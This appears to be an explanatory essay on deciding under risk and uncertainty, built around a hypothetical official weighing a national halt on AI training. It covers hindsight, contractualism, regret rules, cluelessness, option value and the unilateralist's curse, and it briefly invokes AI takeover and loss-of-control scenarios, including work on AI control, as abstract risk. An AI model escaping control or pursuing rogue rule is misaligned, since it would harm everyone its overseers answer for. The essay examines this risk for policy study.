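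Careful survivors could study the designs, look for near misses and conclude that they had been lucky. But they would then be assessing the risk as it was when someone took it, and people at the time could have attempted the same assessment. Surviving to enjoy the benefits would not by itself qualify them to say that the risk was worth taking.

The same effect can make inaction look wiser than it was. If the official does not sign and nothing happens, her colleagues will appear to have been right to dismiss the danger. But if one of the systems kills everyone, nobody will be left to say that she should have signed. People who advised doing nothing will therefore look right after years without a catastrophe, even if they were wrong about the risk.

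### Glad afterwards

The official may use "vindication" to mean simply that people will later be glad of what she did. Expecting to be glad of an act can be good evidence that one should do it. Harman gives an example in which this reasoning seems fine. One evening she had to choose between working on a paper and seeing a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work.

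The same reasoning fails in other cases. Parents of a deaf baby must decide whether to give him a cochlear implant, which would let him take part in the hearing world. If they decline, his deafness will shape his character, interests and friendships. They will love the man he becomes and will not wish he were someone else, so they can predict that they will be glad they declined. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant, even though their later gladness would be reasonable. She says the same of a girl who has a child at fourteen, the case that Lang took from Wallace.

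These examples are a problem for a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires, according to which you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer it and will be no worse placed to judge. The matching principle for beliefs is plausible because the aim of belief is always truth, which does not change with time. Reasonable preferences do change, because they depend partly on whom we love. The parents do not yet love the grown man their son would become, so they cannot now rely on a preference that would depend on that love.

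Asking which choice would leave a person more glad doesn't rescue the reasoning either, because the wrong choice can leave her gladder. Harman gives the example of Mary, who has four children and is only just managing. Mary knows that a fifth would make her and the other four considerably worse off, so she should not have one. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible. If she does, she will be much gladder of her choice, because she will love the child and find the thought of its not existing unbearable.

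Harman still thinks the reasoning about the paper was good. Working on the paper was the better choice, which explains both why she should have done it and why she would be glad she had. Her gladness would be a sign that the choice was better, but it wouldn't make the choice better. Gladness stops being a reliable sign if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from love for a particular person or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

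At least two of these conditions could easily apply to the gratitude of later generations. If six quiet months follow the halt, people may credit the halt on misleading evidence. A measure that stops an industry also changes where people work and whom they meet, and eventually which children are born. A century later, many people might owe their existence to the halt. They and everyone who loves them would have reason to be glad that history went as it did, whether or not the halt was wise. Without the halt, different people would have existed, and they would have had just as much reason to be glad that nobody ordered one.

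Predicting other people's gratitude raises further difficulties. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) describes an old circus clown who told French television viewers that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but it would not have justified what he did. Howard explains that the father would have been considering only one future, when the boy might have grown up with sound legs and been glad of that instead. According to Howard, a child's later attitudes can help to justify a decision only if the parent considers the attitudes the child would have in every relevant possible future.

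Howard focuses on parents partly to set aside the question of whether the person deciding has the authority to decide. The official cannot set that question aside, for the same reason Williams's trustee could not. Even if she could, she would have to consider the people who would be grateful for the halt, the people who would have been grateful if there had been no halt, and the futures in which no one is alive to be grateful.

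In the essay that introduced Gauguin, Williams had already made a related point about how people judge their own lives. John Rawls had advised people to choose so that they need never blame themselves, however things turn out. Williams replied that the later self who judges will have desires and standards that the earlier choices helped to form, so there is no fixed judge whose verdict one could aim at. Something similar can happen to a country. A government that halts training may create a new agency, new university courses and a profession of inspectors. Twenty years later, the people best qualified to assess the halt will include many whose careers began with it. If the government lets training continue, many of the experts will have made their careers in the AI industry.

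### Whose complaint counts in advance

Philosophers who work on risk also use "ex post" for something different from a verdict on what happened. The term comes up in debates about contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two of the theory's restrictions. An objection has to come from the standpoint of a single person, so many small objections cannot add up to a large one. And it is unreasonable to reject a principle because of a burden if every alternative would impose a much greater burden on somebody else. Under these restrictions, it is wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort.

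Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. In an example that Endörfer discusses, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by a falling aircraft part. One of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses an arm this way. Ex ante contractualists compare people's burdens before any harm occurs. They permit flying because giving up air travel would be a larger burden than a one-in-a-million risk. Ex post contractualists point out that with ten million people at risk, somebody will almost certainly be severely injured. They give that person's complaint its full weight, even though nobody can yet say who it will be, and this seems to forbid flying. Most people find that conclusion far too strict.

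Endörfer stresses that "ex post" here refers to the expected outcome, not the actual one. Ex post contractualists reach their verdict before any plane takes off, and they would not withdraw it if, by luck, nobody was ever hit. So the official can't cite them to support waiting to see how the halt turns out.

She could use either version of the theory before she signs, though the two might give her different answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt delays new medicines by six months, that somebody is almost certain to die as a result, and that the risk to any given person is one in a million. Without the halt, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies. On the ex ante version, each person compares a one-in-a-million risk with a one-in-ten risk, and nobody could reasonably object to the halt. On the ex post version, the patient's death is foreseeable and counts in full. Everyone would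 die together in the catastrophe, so the chance that it kills even one person is only 10%, and Endörfer allows that ex post contractualists may discount harms that fall short of being foreseeable. The complaint of one unknown patient might then be enough to block the halt, which seems absurd and shows why critics find the ex post version too restrictive.

Endörfer nevertheless prefers the ex post version, arguing that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why Jeb should be compensated for the whole loss of his arm. On their view, Jeb could complain only about a one-in-a-million risk, so they can offer him no more than a correspondingly tiny sum. Endörfer calls this callous. If he is right, the official could be justified in ordering the halt and still owe full compensation to the people it foreseeably harmed, even if the halt succeeded.

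*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, which weights complaints by the objective risk a person faces instead of by what anyone knows about it. The official would find this hard to apply. It may already be settled whether the systems now in training are controllable. If so, the objective risk could be close to zero or close to one, and she cannot find out which before she signs.

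### What better-informed judges would say

The official has a better reply than any of these. People in the future will know more than she does. If she has good reason to think they will endorse the halt, that seems to count in its favour today, just as a second opinion from a better-informed doctor would.

Advice from better-informed people matters once it arrives. If a chemist who has tested the drugs tells Jill that B is the cure, she should prescribe B. Philosophers who tie obligation to a person's evidence disagree about how to describe such cases. Michael Zimmerman holds that what we ought to do depends on our present evidence, while Kiesewetter argues that this is the wrong evidence to use and leads to an implausible account of advice. But Jill can follow the chemist's advice only after she has heard it.

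Suppose Jill learns that the chemist will finish his tests tomorrow. She can then be certain that he will be better informed than she is now and will recommend B or C instead of A. It would be a disastrous mistake to infer that she should reject A today, because she can't improve on A without knowing which drug he will recommend.

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) defend the advice in their title. They have in mind policies that are slightly worse for each person in expectation but much better for whoever ends up worst off. Their advice is easy to follow if full information would favour the same policy however the facts turned out. Neither Jill's case nor the official's meets this condition. Full information would favour B or C in Jill's case, depending on the facts, and in the official's it might show that the halt was essential or that it was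 pointless.

Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, go further and question whether objective "oughts" have special authority even when we know what they are. They start from a case with the same structure as Jill's. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts. Closing the right floodgate would save all ten and closing the wrong one would drown them, while closing a third gate is sure to save nine. Muñoz and Spencer argue that we should give up the common intuition that the subjective "ought" is only a substitute, to be dropped as soon as we learn anything about the objective one.

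Jill's prediction does give her a reason to wait. She can prescribe the cure tomorrow and gain 100 instead of 70, so waiting is better as long as John's extra day of itching subtracts less than 30. Similarly, if the inquiry could report before the official signed, she would order the halt only after an alarming report. The expected value of waiting would then be 0.25 × 30.7, or about 7.7, compared with 5.5 for signing now. Waiting would be better unless the delay reduced its value by more than about 2.2, which it might well do if, for example, the most worrying system will finish training next week. But in general, someone who expects better-informed judges to appear soon has a reason to hear them first and to choose steps that are easy to reverse in the meantime.

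A forecast of later opinion can also be evidence if it rests on something the official has not yet taken into account. Suppose she learns that a safety team with full access to one of the systems has drafted a warning but not published it. She can predict that historians will cite the draft, and she should raise her estimate of the danger now because of what the team found. Raising it again because historians will agree with the draft would count the same evidence twice.

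Most people who say that history will prove them right have no such document. They expect later judges to agree with them because they think they are right. The averaging rule doesn't forbid this, because it applies to a person's forecasts of her own estimates. The official can consistently expect her colleagues to change their minds if she thinks they have overlooked something, and they can expect the same of her on the same grounds. But each side derives its forecast from the disputed opinion, so neither can use the forecast to support that opinion. A record of earlier disagreements would be more useful. If the official and her colleagues had disagreed about the safety of a dozen previous systems, and tests had usually shown that she was right, that would be a reason to give her judgement more weight when she signs.

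## What if nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes?

The official's calculation depends on a probability that she and her colleagues disagree about. Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without probabilities, or with only a range of them, and under some of these rules she should sign. Suppose, for example, that she can halt training alone, seek a joint slowdown with other governments, or do nothing, and that AI on its present course will prove either catastrophic or safe. In the invented figures below, a needless halt is worse, relative to a catastrophe, than it was in her earlier figures.

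| | AI would be catastrophic | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Halt alone | −200 | −100 |
| Seek a joint slowdown | −400 | −10 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | 0 |

If AI would be catastrophic, halting alone has the least bad outcome because it takes effect at once, while a joint slowdown takes months to negotiate and leaves more of the danger in place. If AI is safe, a joint slowdown does little harm because it is gradual, whereas halting alone closes an industry unnecessarily.

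### The worst outcome and the worst mistake

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Halting alone has a worst outcome of −200, compared with −400 and −1,000 for the other options, so the official should choose it under this rule. The rule is extremely pessimistic, since she would have to make the same choice even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

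Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, introduced a different rule, minimax regret. An option's regret in a given state of the world is how far its result falls short of the best available in that state, and the rule is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. If AI would be catastrophic, halting alone gives the best result, −200, so the joint slowdown has a regret of 200 and doing nothing a regret of 800. If AI is safe, doing nothing gives the best result, 0, so halting alone has a regret of 100 and the joint slowdown a regret of 10. The largest regrets are 100 for halting alone, 200 for the joint slowdown and 800 for doing nothing, so the official should again halt alone.

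Regret here measures how far a choice fell short of the best available result, as judged afterwards by a fully informed critic. This differs from the agent-regret of Williams's lorry driver, which is a feeling. Minimax regret is the one standard rule that builds such hindsight into the choice. It also gives the sensible answer for Jill, the doctor with three drugs, which is to choose drug A. That drug can fall short of the best result by at most 30, while guessing between B and C could fall short by 1,100.

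The rule does not give the official the support she wanted from later vindication. She has to work out the regrets before she signs, for every state on her list, including those in which no critic survives. A critic who would find the halt needless counts as much as one who would find it essential, so the rule gives her no reason to favour the future in which people thank her.

Maximin and minimax regret can disagree. If a needless halt scored −250 instead of −100, the worst outcome of halting alone would still be better than −400, so she would still halt alone under maximin. But the largest regret from halting alone would be 250, so under minimax regret she would switch to the joint slowdown.

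Expected value gives a different answer over a wide range. If p is the probability that AI would be catastrophic, the expected values are

halt alone: −200p − 100(1 − p) = −100 − 100p

joint slowdown: −400p − 10(1 − p) = −10 − 390p

do nothing: −1,000p.

Halting alone has a higher expected value than the joint slowdown only if 290p is greater than 90, where p is the chance of catastrophe, so p must be above about 31%. The joint slowdown beats doing nothing once p exceeds about 1.6%. The medians of 5% and 10% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers fall between those figures, so the joint slowdown has the highest expected value at both. Someone who follows maximin or minimax regret would still halt alone, because neither rule uses probabilities and the choice is therefore the same whether the chance is 2% or 60%.

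Minimax regret also allows an option the official would reject to change her choice between halting alone and the joint slowdown, and it is hard to see why it should. Suppose someone proposes speeding AI up, which would be worth +150 if AI is safe and −1,000 if it is not. Under the rule she would reject this, because its largest regret is 800. But the proposal raises the best available result in the safe state from 0 to 150, which raises the regret of a needless halt from 100 to 250. The joint slowdown's largest regret is still 200, so she should now prefer it to halting alone.

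### One missing possibility

The table also covers only states in which a halt helps or is unnecessary. Suppose the leading companies at home are careful enough to avoid a catastrophe, though with some losses, and halting them would let a less careful developer abroad take the lead and cause one. Adding this state doesn't change any of the earlier figures.

| | AI would be catastrophic | AI is safe | A halt hands over the lead | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
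|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt alone | −200 | −100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 900 |
| Seek a joint slowdown | −400 | −10 | −100 | −400 | 200 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | 0 | −100 | −1,000 | 800 |

Under both maximin and minimax regret, the official should now seek the joint slowdown. Adding one possibility she had overlooked changed halting alone from the option with the lowest maximum regret to the one with the highest. This happens even if she thinks the possibility is unlikely, because both rules give full weight to everything on the list.

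Adding another possibility could change the result again. If negotiations might push a rival into a secret race that ends in catastrophe, the joint slowdown also has a worst outcome of −1,000, and all three options tie under maximin. The results of rules that don't use probabilities therefore depend heavily on which possibilities are listed, and the rules include no method for choosing them.

Expected value changes less abruptly, because an unlikely state changes the sum only a little. If there is a 5% chance that a halt would hand over the lead, halting alone beats the joint slowdown only if the chance that AI would be catastrophic exceeds 45%, up from 31%. If the chance of handing over the lead is above about 18%, halting alone is never the best option, however likely catastrophe is. But the official can make this calculation only if she has thought of the third state and can roughly estimate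 its probability.

### A range of probabilities

She may feel that she knows too little to give a single probability but enough to say something about the chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a way of representing this state of mind with a set of probabilities, which can be pictured as a committee whose members each hold a definite view. In the two-state table, suppose that her committee covers every chance of catastrophe from 0% to 70%, the range containing the middle 90% of the researchers' answers that Kauk analysed.

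Her choice then depends on how she treats disagreement within the committee. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several methods. A pessimist can compare the lowest expected value that any member gives each option. These are −170 for the lone halt, −283 for the joint slowdown and −700 for doing nothing, so the pessimist halts. An optimist compares the highest values, which are −100, −10 and 0 respectively, and does nothing. A more permissive rule, maximality, excludes an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it. That isn't true of any option here, so she may choose any of the three.

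A narrower range of probabilities would help. If the lowest probability on the committee were 2%, every member would prefer the joint slowdown to doing nothing, so maximality would rule out doing nothing. If it were 1%, doing nothing would still be permissible. Probably nobody has good enough evidence about AI to tell 1% from 2%.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a more general worry about sets of probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets in turn. The first pays 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the second pays 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taken separately, each bet is neither better nor worse than refusing it, so refusing both seems permissible. Yet accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga concluded that no rule for choosing with sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both, but later acknowledged that one kind of rule does. Other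 philosophers think that refusing both can be legitimate.

The official could face the same problem. A government that regards halting and not halting as incomparable might order a halt, abandon it after a month and then order another, and each step would be permissible at the time. It could suffer the disadvantages of a halt without getting much protection.

Maximality permits her to sign only in the sense that, on her evidence, the consequences do not rule it out. But it also permits her colleagues to do nothing, and anyone able to obstruct the halt could probably claim the same permission. It also does not answer the complaint that Williams's trustee had no authority to take the risk, even when it was a good one.

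### Whether the consequences can guide her at all

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that our ignorance about consequences goes much deeper. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his reasoning. Many acts affect which people are later born, and those people's acts affect who is born after them, so we can foresee only a tiny fraction of the consequences. If rightness depends on all of an act's consequences, we can hardly tell whether any important act is right or wrong, even Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust. Since we obviously can tell that Hitler acted wrongly, Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false.

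Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, accepts much of this about actual results. Helping an old lady across the road delays a few other people by seconds, which can change which children they conceive. The unforeseen effects don't cancel out over time, because the sum of many independent gains and losses tends to drift further from zero. She concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that any act will turn out better than its alternative once all the consequences are counted.

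This is a problem for anyone who expects results to vindicate them. A historian writing a century after the halt would know its effects up to then, but would be as ignorant of its later effects as the official is now.

Greaves thinks the problem mostly doesn't affect expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. We should give the two stories the same probability, so they cancel in the calculation even though the actual effects will not. Lenman rejects the principle behind this step, that we should give possibilities equal probability if we have no more reason to believe one than another. Applied without limits, it leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about a book's colour, the chance that it is red seems to be a half if you divide the possibilities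 into red and not red, but much less if you list all the colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be true, since we rely on one whenever we give even odds on a coin we know nothing about.

She finds a harder problem in cases where we have specific reasons on both sides that are not symmetrical. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also affect the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both for and against a larger population. Nobody knows how to weigh these arguments. She says a government deciding whether to go to war is in the same position. The official clearly is too, because a halt might give researchers time to make AI safer, but it might also give a reckless rival time to catch up, and we have no reason to treat those effects as equal and opposite.

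Greaves considers three accounts of what the official may do when the members of such a committee disagree about which act is best. On a liberal account, which matches maximality, she may take any option unless every member prefers the same alternative to it. On a restrictive account, she may take an option only if no member prefers another, which would rule out everything open to her. On the third account, there may be no fact of the matter about whether she may sign. Greaves thinks this account best captures how uncomfortable such decisions feel. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) argues that maximality, combined with our ignorance of indirect effects, is in tension with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money.

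Greaves is unsure how much this should trouble us. People choose careers and decide whether to have children with inconclusive arguments on both sides, and most of them do not feel paralysed. That is more reassuring about ordinary choices than about an order that stops a whole industry, because such an order imposes a guess on millions of other people.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues against an assumption all these methods share, that the official can at least list what might happen. The possibilities we have thought of are broad categories, such as "AI takes over", and each covers futures of very different value. Everything else goes into a catch-all category that we know almost nothing about. Our list may also be biased, for example because people who like to act think more readily of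 reasons for acting. DiGiovanni therefore gives each category a range of values, and says that one strategy is better than another only if it does better under every reasonable way of assigning those values.

DiGiovanni tests this on research into AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. Using figures he says he made up, he supposes that the work makes rule by rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely and rule by benevolent humans 1 point more likely. If the future is worth 0.7 under rogue AI and 2.0 under benevolent humans, the work raises the future's expected value by 0.0058. If the future under benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, because they might, for example, permanently lock in mistaken values, the work lowers it by 0.0122. He sees no way to justify choosing 2.0 over 0.2 or the reverse, and concludes that an impartial altruist has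 no reason to prefer the work to doing nothing.

His argument is strongest for someone who gives equal weight to everything that will ever matter, including what happens in distant galaxies. He accepts that overlooked considerations matter less for more local goals. A public official's main duty is to people alive now and their near descendants, and she can be confident that an AI catastrophe would be terrible for them. She therefore knows which outcome to try to avoid, but she still has to find out whether a lone halt would avoid it. The column missing from her first table concerned that question.

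Some replies offer more hope of coping with unawareness. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* treats unawareness as a lack of time to think through what we already know, so that more deliberation can reduce it as far as we like, and compares this to chess engines. But chess has fixed rules, and governments can make moves that nobody has listed. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021) points out that we do learn to recognise situations in which we are probably missing something, even though we cannot know what it is. A national halt to AI training looks like such a situation, because it would be new and would affect rivals whose plans are secret.

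Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, suggest setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. The main difficulty with this approach is that it can produce circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the official is clueless about whether her halt makes a catastrophe more or less likely, the remaining effects might be lost wages and delayed medicines, in which case she should not sign. But she may not be able to separate the effects so neatly, because the workers who would lose their wages are also among the people a catastrophe would kill.

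### Doing nothing has unknown effects too

Arguments like these do not support leaving things alone, though people often take them that way. If the official does not sign, the systems now in training will be finished, and she knows no more about the distant effects of finishing them than about those of stopping them. DiGiovanni says explicitly that he is not favouring inaction. If nobody can rank the consequences, neither she nor her colleagues can appeal to them.

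The decision would then depend on other considerations, such as whether she has the authority to act and whether the people affected have agreed. These probably count against a unilateral halt, because its expected benefits were her main reason for overriding other people's choices. But they give her colleagues only a limited advantage, because companies that train dangerous systems also expose people to a risk without their agreement, and a government that permits this is partly responsible.

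### "Better safe than sorry" points both ways

The saying appears to favour the halt. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, made a proposal in July 2026 based on a similar idea. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its members want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until 2040, so that the world is ready for it.

Precaution can also be a reason to move quickly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will eventually die, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a man expects to live another 40 years, but would live another 400 if superintelligence went well and die at once if it went badly. Counting only his expected years of life, he should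 accept any risk of death below 90%. Bostrom finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, though in many versions of his model it is best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who already exist. An online version warns that the analysis sets aside the aim of minimising extinction risk, which would matter to an overall judgement. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient may accept a 30% risk of dying in an operation, but a surgeon may not operate on the whole ward because one patient would have agreed. The same objection applies to an imposed delay if it deprives patients of a cure they would have taken a risk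 to get.

The saying cannot settle the matter because, in the three-state table, halting alone and doing nothing both have a worst outcome of −1,000. Someone who wants above all to avoid disaster can therefore object to either option by pointing to its worst outcome. Using the saying as an argument requires first deciding which disaster to guard against, and the official and her colleagues disagree about that.

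### What irreversibility adds

She may have a better argument in the fact that a halt can end and extinction cannot. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave this kind of reasoning an exact form for decisions about developing wild land. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam worth 10. There is a 30% chance that the valley is worth 30, perhaps because of a plant that grows nowhere else, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Its expected value is 9, so the dam looks better. But a survey next year will show whether the plant is there, and if it is not, the government can still build a dam, which will then be worth 9 because of the delay. The expected value of waiting is

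0.30 × 30 + 0.70 × 9 = 9 + 6.3 = 15.3.

Waiting is now better than building. Without the survey, waiting would be worth only 9, and the government should build at once. The difference of 6.3 is the quasi-option value, which Traeger (2014) describes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* as the value of learning if one preserves the land in the meantime.

Keeping an option open is therefore valuable only if one expects to learn something that could change the decision. A six-month halt might be very valuable if researchers use it to test the stopped systems. If the researchers just go home, the official will know little more at the end than she did at the start.

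She also has to ask which effects of her halt would be irreversible. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible as well as its benefits. Lifting the halt would not bring back patients who died waiting for a medicine it delayed. Other governments may refuse to negotiate with a country that has already stopped, since it has little left to offer them. If she sought a joint slowdown first, she could still order a halt alone later, unless one of the systems in training escaped control before the talks finished. If a rival takes the lead during the six months, cancelling her order may not be enough to get it back.

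## Why are people who act alone more likely to be mistaken?

If other people could have taken the same step as the official and chose not to, their restraint is evidence that she has overestimated the halt's value. So far she has treated her own estimate as the best guess available, without taking this evidence into account. In their paper on the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much difference such evidence can make. They assume that everyone is honest, well-meaning and equally good at judging.

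### How the errors add up

Suppose any of N people could carry out some act alone. None of them knows V, the act's true value compared with not doing it. Each person's estimate equals V plus an error, and the errors are independent, meaning that knowing one person's error doesn't help predict anyone else's. Each person acts if their own estimate is above zero.

Now suppose that V is negative, so that nobody ought to act. A person will act by mistake if their error is larger than −V, because that pushes their estimate above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, each person refrains with probability F(−V). The errors are independent, so the probability that all N refrain is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The act happens unless everyone refrains, which gives

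P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Let V be −1, and let the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. F(1) is then about 0.8413, and one person deciding alone mistakenly acts 15.9% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.8413^4, or 49.9%. The table also covers the opposite mistake, in which nobody takes an action worth +1 because everyone underestimates it.

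| People able to act | A harmful act (−1) happens | A good act (+1) does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 96.8% | almost never |

Each additional person who can act alone is another chance for a harmful mistake. Many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, for example, and it took only one. A good act fails to happen only if everyone is too pessimistic about it. The group's average estimate of an act's value gets more accurate as the group grows, but this doesn't prevent the mistake, because whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate.

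### The person who is surest of vindication

Everyone in the model is estimating the value of the same act, so the person with the highest estimate also has the error that most favours acting. If the act's true value is −1, the highest estimate averages +0.16 among five people and +0.87 among twenty. The act's strongest supporter will therefore tend to think it clearly good, and will be more confident than anyone else that later events will show this. If people act on that confidence, those who act will tend to be the ones who overestimated most.

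Even if the official is the only person in her country who can sign the order, N is more than one, because the power will pass to her successors. If twenty people hold it in turn and consider similar evidence, the order will probably come from one of the most alarmed among them. For the same reason, being the first to act is some evidence of acting too early, as *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out in applying the model to campaigns on behalf of AI systems that might be able to suffer.

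Real people are not equally reliable, and the person with the highest estimate may know something the others don't. The unpublished warning from a safety team, or a record of being right in earlier disagreements, would be evidence that the official does. Her confidence is not evidence of this, because she would feel just as confident if she had made the largest error.

### Judging as if nobody else would act

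People can correct for the curse without talking to each other. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so a careful bidder offers less than the item seems to be worth. Someone who could act alone can make a similar correction by asking what the act would be worth if nobody else were willing to do it. They can ignore cases where somebody else is willing, because the act will then happen anyway.

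Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a person's estimate of an act's value should be before they act on it. The threshold is 0 for a person deciding alone, 0.54 for each of two people and 1 for each of four. They assume that the true values of such acts also follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variation in people's estimates then comes from error, so someone whose estimate is 0.54 should expect the act to be worth only half as much, 0.27. If they are one of two people and suppose that the other's estimate was too low to act on, the expected value falls to zero, so they should refrain if their own estimate is any lower than 0.54.

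With the correction, each of four people acts only on an estimate above 1, and the chance that at least one of them carries out an act worth −1 falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. But an act worth +1 then fails to happen about 6% of the time instead of almost never.

These thresholds also depend on everyone knowing how many people could act, how large their errors tend to be, and that the others are using the same threshold. The official knows none of this, so she cannot determine the right threshold for her halt. She can conclude only that it should be above zero, and higher still if many others could have acted.

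Some evidence suggests that people make too little of this correction. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants often imposed a risky event on everyone when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which made them more cautious. This caution usually wasn't enough to prevent the error, but it reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The official is in a fairly similar position, so she may be less prone to the error than most.

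One of the experiments was a game in which a group opens box A unless any member insists on box B. Each player receives a private tip about which box holds the prize and is told how reliable the tip is. Baldava's computer model of the game, *Unilateralist*, approximates the results. In groups of three playing for a cent, players insisted on box B if their tip was at least about 76% reliable, close to the best threshold of 75%. In groups of forty, the best threshold rises to about 96%, but the players' threshold rose only to about 77%. They seem to have barely noticed that more people could mistakenly insist on box B.

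### When one refusal is enough

The table's two columns swap when any member of the group can block an act. If any of five governments can veto a joint slowdown worth +1, and all five want what is best for the world, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one will veto it. A government considering a veto should therefore imagine that all the others are in favour, and ask whether it has underestimated the slowdown's value. It should distrust any expectation that later events will vindicate its refusal as much as the official should distrust hers.

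Some decisions about AI need only one willing party. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that its training produced, is probably the clearest case, because anyone can then copy and run the model. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that the developer can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards after such a release, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which the newsletter Interconnects considered a true frontier model, and promised to release its weights eleven days after the launch. If releasing such a model's weights is a mistake, other developers can't prevent it by withholding their own. One party could also act alone to publish a dangerous technique or carry out a pivotal act, a single large act meant to move the world off a path to AI catastrophe.

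The unilateralist's curse is milder when others can undo the act. Even then, they may notice the harm late, waste resources reversing it, or get into a conflict in which they and the person who acted keep undoing each other's work.

A worldwide slowdown has the opposite form, because it needs every major developer to take part. Anthropic said in a 2026 report, covered by the Irish news site The Journal, that one would probably be good, but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. The official's halt combines the two forms. She can stop training in her own country without anyone's help, but any other country with a capable AI industry could prevent a worldwide halt by continuing to train.

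The curse arises among people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, so it doesn't explain every refusal to slow down. Axios describes the American laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. A company that carries on for this reason may have judged the value of a slowdown correctly. An enforceable agreement might then achieve a lot, but asking the company to correct its estimate would not help.

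### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for such situations. People who are acting for the common good and could do or block something alone should make themselves less likely to do so, enough that the curse no longer produces too many unilateral acts or vetoes. The paper describes three ways to achieve this.

People can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. In an invented example from *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, ten organisations each have a 90% chance of judging a campaign correctly. The chance that none of them wrongly launches it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If reviewing their own and each other's reasoning cuts each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance rises to about 74%. But sharing takes time, the people involved may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information itself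 is dangerous. They may also still disagree after hearing everything.

People can instead correct their beliefs. Judging as if nobody else would act is one way to do this, and taking account of known disagreement is another. Suppose that the official's four closest colleagues put the chance that the halt averts a catastrophe at 2%, compared with her 10%. On the scale she used at first, each of them would value the halt at −2.9 and she would value it at +5.5. If all five are equally reliable and reached their estimates independently, the best estimate is the average:

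(5.5 − 4 × 2.9) / 5 = −1.2.

The official should then conclude that the halt is probably a bad bet. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree. Real people start from different assumptions, and she may reasonably doubt that her colleagues are as reliable as she is, although they can have the same doubt about her.

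The third way is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion, or as Bostrom and colleagues put it, to "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule for choosing who decides will help. If only the tallest of five people may act, the chance that someone takes the act worth −1 falls from 57.8% to 15.9%, because only one person's error matters. A majority vote lowers it to about 3%. If a vote is impossible, each person can choose to act only if they think most of the others would vote in favour. The official could follow this rule and still argue in public that her colleagues are making a terrible mistake.

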